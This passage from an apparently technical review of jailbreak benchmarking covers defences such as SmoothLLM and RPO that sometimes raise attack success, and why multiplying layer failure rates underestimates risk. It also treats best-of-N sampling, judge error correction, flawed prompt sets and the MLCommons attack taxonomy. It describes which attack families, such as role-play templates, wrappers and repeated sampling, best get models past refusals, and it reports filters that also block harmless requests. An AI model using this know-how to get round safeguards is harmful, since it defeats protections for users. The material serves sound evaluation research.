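| GradSafe (screens prompts using the model's gradients) | Open | 38.3% → 36.8% | 9.5% | −3.0 |
| RPO (adds an optimised safety text) | Open | 37.9% → 41.2% | 17.7% | −1.8 |

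The output filter stopped the most attacks on hosted models, but it also reduced their multiple-choice score from 89.2% to 28.6%.

Attacks sometimes made answers less harmful than they were in the runs without an attack. Ministral-8B, a small open model, complied with 55.2% of the plain harmful requests but with only 24.8% on average after an attack. It often failed to understand the disguised version. Across the open models, attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one on 20.3% of prompts, compared with 4.2% for the hosted models.

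### When a defence makes things worse

The change in the success rate is the share of attacks that newly succeed minus the share that are stopped. SmoothLLM lowered the rate by 3.8 points on the hosted models, but 6.7% of attacks newly succeeded, so it must have stopped about 10.5%. With RPO, about 14.5% were stopped and 17.7% newly succeeded. RPO cut the success rates of two attack methods by 36 points each and raised those of four others by 15 to 26 points.

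RPO does not appear to have helped reliably, since even the direction of its average effect depends on the judge. It raised the success rate by 3.2 points under the main judge. It lowered the rate by 0.8 points under a second judge, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and by 2.0 points under a simple check for refusal phrases.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) looked for harmful effects more directly. They sent 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources to six open models, with no defence and with five defences for single messages. The prompts were fluent text with the harmful intent spread throughout, whereas many such defences were designed for attacks that add strings of odd characters.

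| Defence | Success on Phi-4 | Success on Granite 4.1 | Highest among the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filtering | 11% | 52% | 5% |

In 11 of the 30 combinations, attacks succeeded more often than on the same model without a defence, and this happened at least once with every defence. The largest rise was on Phi-4, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that scrambling characters leaves the request intelligible but makes it look less like the text the model was trained to refuse. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some words and has the model fill them in, which may rebuild the attack.

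Some of the eleven rises are probably not real effects. Perplexity filtering (which looks for statistically unusual text) and Erase-and-Check (which deletes parts of a prompt and runs a filter on the rest) are designed only to block prompts. They shouldn't make a model more willing to answer, yet they account for five of the rises, including the one from 0% to 11%. Random variation between runs, or some difference in how the researchers did them, seems a more likely cause.

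The other six rises involve defences that rewrite the prompt and could plausibly do harm. The largest rise has a p-value of about 0.03, before correcting for 30 comparisons. Phi-4 did worse with all three rewriting defences, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all three share one baseline run. If that run's 24% was low by chance, all three defences would look harmful. Running the baseline several times would help settle this.

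Researchers should report such results even when they are uncertain. If they dismiss the rises as noise but keep equally noisy improvements, a useless defence will look useful. SmoothLLM's only improvement in this study, from 56% to 49% on Granite, was also not statistically significant. Published alone, it would suggest a modest benefit, even though the average over six models rose from 13.3% to 15.2%.

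Averages can mislead too. Self-Denoised Smoothing had the lowest mean attack success rate, 10.7%, because it halved the rate on Granite. A company that chose it for Phi-4 on that basis could end up with more successful attacks than with no defense. Without the baseline run, SmoothLLM would appear to stop 62% of attacks on Phi-4, and nobody would notice that the model stopped 76% on its own.

### Why the rates of separate layers cannot be multiplied

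Developers often test each layer separately and then multiply the attack success rates. Suppose a model complies with 20% of attacks and a filter catches 90%. If the model also complies with 20% of the attacks that get past the filter, the combined success rate is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

This calculation assumes that the filter is as good at catching attacks that work on the model as attacks that don't. Suppose it catches only 60% of the ones that work. Out of 1,000 attacks:

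| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would comply | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Model would refuse | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The filter still catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks, but 80 succeed, so the true success rate is 8%, four times the estimate. The model would have refused most of the attacks the filter caught even without the filter.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If attacks get past one layer with probability p₁ and past the other with probability p₂, the probability of getting past both is

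p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures on the same prompts. Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if ρ is zero. In the example, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.1, so the square root is 0.12, and a correlation of 0.5 raises the rate at which both layers fail from 0.02 to 0.08. The two separate rates are consistent with any combined rate from 0% to 10%. If the filter caught every attack that would otherwise work, multiplication would overestimate the risk.

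In practice, multiplication more often seems to underestimate the attack success that remains when filters are combined. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences alone and in combination. Two output filters reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% separately. Multiplying the remainders (0.330 × 0.292) suggests a joint reduction of 90.4%, but the measured reduction was 83.7%. With a pair of input filters added, the measured reduction was 94.6%, while multiplication suggests 97.1%. These figures are averages over five attacks and two models, so they don't measure the correlation between filter failures directly, but overlapping failures would produce shortfalls in this direction.

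Layers can fail together without sharing a design flaw, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and recorded which harmful requests got through each. The requests that got through any two safeguards did not overlap clearly more than those that succeeded in two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard. They then tested the assembled stack. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, the attack success rate estimated from the separate layers was lower than the stack's actual rate. The estimated refusal rate for harmless requests was also too low, at 60% compared with an actual 83%.

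Layers of defense can stop more attacks when they are less similar. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance that an attack both works and escapes detection by multiplying the attack success rate by the detector's miss rate, ASR × (1 − TPR). This is correct if the miss rate is measured only on attacks that worked. If it is measured on all attacks, the formula has the same flaw as the 2% estimate.

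A chain of questions raises a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of their classifiers with a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would violate the independence assumption, because an attacker who has one can get answers at nearly every step.

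Testers can get the right figure from a fixed suite by running the model and the filter on the same prompts, recording both results for each, and counting the prompts that get past both. They also need to attack the assembled system, because one layer may change what the next one receives and attackers adapt to the defenses they face. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one filter reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got through the same filter 19% of the time.

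## Why published attack success rates often cannot be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined published jailbreak studies and found that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers base on them. One of these studies reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, which makes the first look much stronger. A comparison like this is fair only if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its own quantity accurately.

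The first condition would fail if researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The new drug would look better even if it worked no better than the old one, because more people survive two years than three. Both figures may be accurate, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison. A medical journal would probably reject it, but Chouldechova and colleagues found equivalent comparisons in well-cited work on jailbreaks.

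Researchers also want an attack success rate to apply beyond the prompts they tested. To say what it applies to, they need to define success, name the population of harmful requests that their seed prompts represent, and state what the attacker can do. Chouldechova and colleagues call this combination a probabilistic threat model. Most of the studies they discuss choose prompts and a judge without first specifying one, so readers have to guess what the rate estimates.

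### Counting the attempts

The 89% and the 31% come from a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, by Huang and colleagues. Their method leaves the harmful prompt unaltered and varies the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each word. They took eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge decided whether it was harmful. The rival method uses 500 rounds of calculation to develop a string of characters to add to the prompt, but it got only one reply per prompt.

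If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts will succeed at least once 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Researchers can therefore raise the success rate of almost any attack by sampling more replies. A fairer comparison would also have given the rival attack 392 attempts, using strings from its 500 rounds.

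Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per prompt at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. The rival's 31% may well be the higher single-reply rate, although the two figures come from separate runs. The rate for the best of 49 replies rose as sampling became more random. Randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had practically none, and a small chance per reply is enough to make a success likely within 49 attempts.

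The single-reply rate can stay the same while the best-of-49 rate rises, as an extreme example shows. Suppose two sets of 100 prompts both have an average success rate of 20% per attempt. In the first set, 20 prompts always work and 80 never do, so 49 attempts at each prompt still achieve only 20 goals. In the second, every prompt works 20% of the time, so 49 attempts at each will almost certainly achieve all 100. The formula therefore holds for each prompt separately, and using the average rate in it gives only an upper limit. An average success rate of 1% per attempt could mean anything from 1% to 98% over 392 attempts.

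In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this variation between prompts to predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities of the individual prompts. After a large number of attempts N, the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded is roughly proportional to N^(−α). If many prompts have almost no chance of success, α is small and extra attempts raise the success rate slowly. From 100 attempts per prompt, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Each prediction applies only to one combination of prompts, attack, model and judge.

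Some researchers count a prompt as a success only if every attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) does this to find attacks that work reliably. Others require only one successful attempt, yet both measures are called attack success rate. Over ten attempts, a prompt that works 90% of the time would almost always count as a success if one were enough, but only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if all ten had to work.

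More precise labels don't always make rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" has at least two meanings. Some researchers count a goal as achieved if any of their attacks works on it, while others report the success rate of the single attack that works best across all the goals. Two attacks that each work on a different half of the goals would score 100% under the first meaning and 50% under the second.

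### Sending the same prompt again

Jailbreak studies often include a baseline, the success rate of seed prompts with no attack applied. The comparison is useful only if the baseline gets as many attempts as the attacks do. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but the baseline only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models they tested, the baseline was 31% and the best jailbreak reached 88%.

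Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered prompts to that model 50 times each, with its output set to be very random, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. Many of the jailbreaks in the original study had scored below 60%. The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable either. Many of the 160 prompts were also not very harmful, as discussed below, so the 83% overstates how easily repetition gets dangerous answers. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and counts its best result over repeated attempts should first show that it beats sending the unaltered prompt as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a tougher baseline, in which software makes a small random change to the prompt before each attempt.

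Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test with more clearly harmful prompts and a common default setting. When they sent 50 requests to the same Llama model and collected one reply to each, none of the three judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, a judge that looks for refusal phrases found at least one success for all 50 requests, and a stricter judge did so for 25. Some replies were incoherent or irrelevant, which explains at least part of the difference between the judges. Even the stricter judge's result suggests that one refusal is poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

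Chance also affects the comparison between attack and baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that randomness in the attack, the model and the automated judge can change a single success rate, and recommends reading that rate beside the baseline rate.

### Comparing attacks on an equal budget

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave each of 11 jailbreak methods the same number of calls to the target model. Each reply from the target counts as one call, including refusals and blocked replies. They chose this measure because every attack needs the target and because providers limit or suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Testers can also count calls exactly, while outsiders can only estimate how much computation a commercial model uses.

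Which attack method ranks higher can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that uses a second model to search for better wordings succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for a method that makes small random changes to the text. Within 100 calls, the random method was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1 mini, where random changes were behind another method after one attempt but ahead by the fifteenth. A paper that reports results for only one limit on attempts can therefore make either method look better, depending on the limit.

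Simple methods did well when compared on equal terms. Averaged over five models, random changes reached a success rate of 81.3% within 100 calls to the target and beat six of the seven methods that use a second model to write attacks. The best set of hand-written templates reached 90.7% with at most eight calls. One model-driven method came first, with 98.7% and an average of only 3.9 calls, but it made many calls to its attacking model before each call to the target.

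Attacks that use the same number of calls can still differ in price and effort. He and colleagues count calls to the attacking model separately from calls to the target, and acknowledge that neither count includes the length of the prompts, the price or the human work of writing templates. They also test only single messages. An attacker with a free open model and a closely watched account would care most about calls to the target, but a company estimating the cost of its own testing might not.

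Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of attempts can affect success rates. On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, a rewriting attack had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than an attack using nested fiction when each ran as originally configured. When both were limited to five replies, the rewriting attack's rate was 50 points lower. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

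### Prompts that a model need not refuse

Even with equal attempts, a success rate measures safety only if answering the prompts would be harmful. Chu and colleagues used ten prompts for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies forbid. With no attack, 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model. The rate reached 80% to 94% in a few categories, so either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

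Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found the second explanation more convincing. The adult-content category included requests for tips on using dating apps and explanations of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers found no reasonable reading of the companies' policies that forbids answering these requests.

The political category mattered more because Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks worked best there, succeeding over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly banned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten political prompts against the policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited "generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Answering one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

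Most of the prompts asked whether the model could do something but gave too little detail for it to do so. One asked if it could generate policy proposals for a candidate, and Llama 3, one of the models in the original study, asked for more information. Others did not specify that the campaign was political, and the model treated at least one of them as a marketing request. Llama 3 refused the only prompt that clearly violated the policy, so the one clear test in that category was a failed attack. Another reader might sort the seven borderline prompts differently, but a high success rate on them is little evidence of whether OpenAI's models followed its policy.

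Comparisons between categories are also flawed because nobody has made the prompts equally difficult. If the adult-content prompts are mild and the hate-speech prompts are extreme, a model will seem weaker on adult content for that reason alone. The comparison would make more sense if the prompts were a sample of what people really ask, because a difference would show which kind of harm occurs more often in use.

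Older and more popular sets have faults too. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts written by a language model. Twenty-four of them ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that works on that question gets credit for it 24 times. They also found prompts in other sets that no model could answer, such as a request to diagnose cancer from symptoms that the prompt doesn't list. AdvBench was nevertheless the most reused dataset in the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed.

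Souly and colleagues required that leading models refuse each of their 313 prompts and that a person with internet access could answer each one well within an hour. The second requirement makes replies easy to check, and it means that publishing them gives criminals little they couldn't already find. Using 313 prompts also keeps the margin of error on an average score to at most 4.6 percentage points at 90% confidence. With 50 prompts, the same formula gives a margin of up to 12 points, so small differences in a test like that of Nguyen and colleagues could be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

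### How a judge's errors change the rate

The effect of a judge's errors on the success rate can be calculated. Let a be the true share of attacks that succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successful. The judge therefore counts TPR × a real successes. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a, and it adds FPR × (1 − a) of those by mistake:

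observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores from the same judge. In their example, half of all attacks succeed on each system, and the judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time on both. The table shows error rates that produce their figures, with 1,000 attacks on each system.

| | System A | System B |
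|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks that the judge marks as successful | 380 of 500 (TPR 76%) | 450 of 500 (TPR 90%) |
| Failed attacks that the judge marks as successful | 80 of 500 (FPR 16%) | 150 of 500 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |

System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge more readily labels its replies harmful. A paper that reported the judge's 80% accuracy on each system would not reveal this problem.

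Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, an attack had a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. When scored by a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed which model appeared more vulnerable.

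*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges more systematically, against 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. One widely used judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests, but 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. These accuracies are low partly because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded plain refusals, the easy cases. The coin flip in the title therefore describes accuracy on hard cases, not overall accuracy. Still, the difference between models is a reason not to assume that a judge has the same error rate on every model's replies.

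A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts, following the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time. A system that never gives a harmful answer would then show an attack success rate of about 40% over 50 attempts and 98% over 392. This especially inflates the success rates of attacks that rely on many attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that makes random small changes had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. Some of the 96% that He and colleagues found for this kind of attack may be due to such errors, because they relied on one automated classifier. Testers can reduce the problem by collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

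### Correcting the rate

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled. It also gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

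The correction can be less precise than using human labels alone. Suppose people label 100 successful and 100 failed attacks on system B. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, however many other replies the judge has scored. If testers ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen replies, the margin would be about 7 points. At a true rate of 50%, the correction would be more precise only if the judge were right more than about 85% of the time, assuming it made both kinds of error equally often.

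The labels must also come from the system being measured. If testers applied system A's error rates to system B, they would get (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 73%, and the correction would widen the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of failure in real data on biology questions. Judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another, so applying the same correction to both gave high confidence that the worse model was better. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so errors grow as that difference shrinks. With a difference of 0.1, a one-point error in the numerator becomes a ten-point error in the result.

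### Deciding what counts as a success

These corrections depend on people agreeing on what the judge should detect. The simplest automated judges check for refusal phrases and count everything else as a success. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one paper's claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, most of the replies were empty or incoherent.

They built a judge called StrongREJECT, which grades how useful a reply would be to the attacker. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

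score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 to a refusal and to a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. Two earlier judges also used rating scales, but they rated how harmful or unethical a reply was. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, phrase matching overstated success by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank weak attacks above strong ones.

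The explanation seems to be that attacks that prevent refusals often make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues tried 37 attacks on a model with its safety training removed, which answers harmful requests even without an attack. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to get the worst answers from this one. When they applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's scores fell in a similar pattern.

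Nguyen and colleagues compared phrase matching with a trained classifier and with another model following StrongREJECT's instructions. They tested eight kinds of attack on three open models. The table gives the average success rate for four of the attacks and for unaltered prompts.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
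| Repeated refinement by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. In a sample of 50 replies, 31 just translated the request back into English, which no reasonable definition would count as a success. Under the judge that was strictest on translation, the attack succeeded less often than using no attack. But that judge was not the strictest on nested fiction, where it counted many successes and the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues did not have human verdicts for the whole set, so the results show that the judges disagree, but not which one is right in each case.

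Whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 looked weaker also depended on which of the eight judges compared by Wan and colleagues was used. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their single human annotator found almost no difference between the models, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One classifier made Llama 2 look weaker, at 4.4% against 1.9%, mainly because it missed misinformation written by Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged refusals, made Llama 3 look weaker, at 7.7% against 3.5%.

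Grading replies on a scale doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which grade counts as a success. When Wan and colleagues counted grades of 3 or more out of 5, the attack success rate was 4.6%. When they counted only 5s, as some papers do, the same grades gave a rate of 1.3%.

Large differences between attacks can still be clear despite these problems. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters the model's internals to suppress refusal, and under all eight judges its success rate was between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than that of the added string. A reader can reasonably trust a ranking that holds under every judge, even though the size of the gap remains uncertain.

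Judges sometimes disagree because one has made an error, and sometimes because they define success differently. A judge may score whether the model did what it was told or whether the result could cause harm. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, the attack may have succeeded by the first definition but not by the second. Researchers seldom say which definition they use. Of the 76 papers in the review, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm, while 18 left the definition to the judge model.

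### What researchers should report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing rates first define what they are measuring, then make sure that both rates estimate the same kind of quantity. Researchers should also check that answering each seed prompt would count as harmful under their definition, report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack, and correct the rates if the errors differ much. Wan and colleagues would also have them report the judge's instructions, version and cut-off, and use a second judge to check whether the conclusion holds.

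Most of these differences are hard to correct after publication. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the published records were not detailed enough to recalculate the old results. Readers cannot redo the analysis from a table that gives only one percentage per attack. If a suite keeps every reply to every attempt, including the failed ones, they can later count the first reply or the best of 50, apply a better judge, or leave out prompts that turn out to be harmless.

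Red teaming that only looks for examples of undesirable behaviour doesn't need comparable rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues exclude it from their criticism. The tester still has to decide what counts as undesirable.

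## The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark and its paired prompts

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, built a prompt suite to compare plain prompts with attacks. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, testers sent 264 seed prompts to eight models, first unaltered and then disguised by a series of attacks, and the same judge scored all the responses. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the unaltered prompts to 18.65% with the disguised ones. MLCommons also published its judge's error rates, which are inconsistent with those results.

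All eight models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. MLCommons chose the most downloaded models available from one hosting company, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. It excluded closed models partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. It selected ten models, but two became unavailable before testing finished.

The results describe models, not complete products with filters, and every trial is a single message. Cisco (2026) found that single-message tests are a poor guide to longer conversations. The difference between a model's attack success rates in the two kinds of test ranged from −35 to +55 percentage points.

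### Choosing seeds that most models refuse

The seeds come from about 12,000 public practice prompts for AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark of how models respond to plain harmful requests. MLCommons sent these prompts to 12 models and kept those that got an unsafe response from at least two, which gave some evidence that the request was harmful and that a model could answer it. It then kept the 75 prompts in each hazard category that the most models had handled safely, because an attack can only break down a refusal if the model refuses the plain request. Two reviewers chose 24 of each 75, preferring short, clear requests that would be easy to transform.

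This produced 24 seeds in each of 11 categories. MLCommons left out a twelfth category, specialised advice, because its rules allow detailed medical or legal answers that carry a disclaimer. People who use jailbreaks presumably ignore such disclaimers.

The screening may have admitted some seeds by mistake. Every chosen seed had at least two unsafe verdicts from 12 models, so at least 16.7% of the screening verdicts on these seeds were unsafe. With the eight tested models, only 11.08% of responses were judged unsafe overall, and 1.56% (3 of 192) for violent crimes. The tested models may be safer than the screening models. But if the judge sometimes flags safe responses, some seeds will also have passed screening because of two mistaken verdicts, which are unlikely to recur in the main test.

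### Sorting attacks by how they work

The result depends heavily on which attacks are used. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced version 0.5 of the benchmark and tested 39 text models with 1,200 seeds. The share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. The two most effective attacks had a large effect and the least effective had almost none. All attacks counted equally, so adding weak ones would have made every model look more robust.

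Version 0.7 introduced a system for classifying attacks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sort attacks by what the attacker does to the prompt, regardless of the harm the attacker wants. They drafted a tree of classes and tried to place attacks from the literature in it. When an attack fitted two classes or none, they tightened the definitions or changed the tree, until every attack had exactly one place. An attack that combines several methods goes under its main one. The finished tree has four families, eight categories and 17 narrower classes.

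| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Spelling or wording, while keeping the meaning | Individual edits; reusable edits, often found by automated search |
| Encoding abuse | How the text is represented or packaged | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas (structured formats around the request) |
| Overt carriers | The instructions or story around the request | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
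| Composition and ordering | How the parts of the prompt fit together | Content framing; assembly from fragments |

MLCommons published no test results with version 0.7 because it did not know how the judge's errors varied between types of attack. It warned that a judge's average accuracy can hide systematic blind spots (MLCommons, 2026).

Version 1.0 uses 12 attacks, with at least one from each category. MLCommons excluded the content-framing attack from the results after finding that the judge could not assess it properly. The results therefore cover 11 attacks, and one category has no result.

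Role-play and templates had the highest average rate of unsafe responses, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The same models would have had a rate of about 36% on a suite containing only role-play, but less than 15% on one containing only perturbations. The attack family alone doesn't predict the rate either, because encoding abuse and overt carriers each include one strong category and one weak one.

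### The resilience gap

Sending each seed both plain and attacked keeps the harmful goal the same, so testers can see what the attack adds. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe responses to plain prompts − safe responses to attacked prompts

For all eight models together, the gap is 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points. A positive gap means that the attacks made responses less safe. A model that answers every harmful request, with or without an attack, has a gap of zero, so the gap needs to be read alongside the unsafe rates.

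The gap fell from 19.81 points in version 0.5 to 7.57, but this doesn't show that models have improved, because MLCommons changed the models, seeds, attacks and judge.

| Hazard category | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
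| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

With plain prompts, the models gave unsafe responses 13 times as often for sexual content as for violent crimes. Under attack, the two rates were only one percentage point apart. Someone who tested only plain prompts would have concluded that the models were very well protected against requests about violent crime.

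A low rate of unsafe answers to plain prompts can hide this weakness because it shows only that models refuse requests they recognise. MLCommons suggests that the attacks disguise requests so that models no longer recognise them. If so, attacks can overturn the most refusals in the hazards that models refuse most often. Models already answered many of the sexual-content seed prompts, so the attacks had fewer refusals to overturn and could also garble requests that models would otherwise have answered.

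The small decrease for sexual content could easily be chance. The plain rate is based on 192 responses, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and the uncertainty is greater because those responses come from only 24 seeds. Still, sexual content also had the highest plain rate and the smallest gap in version 0.5, so the weak effect of attacks in this category is probably real. The rise for violent crimes is far too large to be sampling error, though some of it could come from the judge.

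### Models that seemed safer under attack

The average gap of 7.57 points describes most of the models poorly. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. This difference between the classes depends partly on MLCommons's choice of 31 billion parameters as the boundary. MLCommons counted Gemma 4 31B, which is right at the boundary, as large. Moving it to the smaller class would reduce that class's average gap to below 16 points.

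Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain prompts. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no model had a negative gap in version 0.5, although Goel and colleagues had anticipated that confusing prompts might make some models look safer.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gives several possible explanations but cannot establish which is right. The models may not have understood the disguised requests, or may have refused because they recognised the disguise. They may also have been robust in the ordinary sense, understanding the requests and refusing because of the harm. Or the judge may not have understood harmful responses written in an unusual form.

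The resilience gap counts all of these as failed attacks, but they have very different implications. Testers could tell most of them apart by applying the same attacks to harmless questions, as with the quiz company's chatbot.

| Why the trial counts as a failed attack | Likely response to a harmless question in the same disguise | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not understand the request | An irrelevant answer | A more capable model may be vulnerable |
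| The model refused the disguise | A refusal | Known attacks fail, but so do some harmless requests |
| The model understood the request and refused the harm | A correct answer | The safeguard works as intended |
| The judge did not understand a harmful response | A correct answer | The attack really succeeded |

The last two cases look the same in the harmless test, so a person would have to read the original responses to tell them apart. Version 1.0 contains no harmless prompts. MLCommons says it may later test separately for refusals caused by the disguise and those caused by the harmful request.

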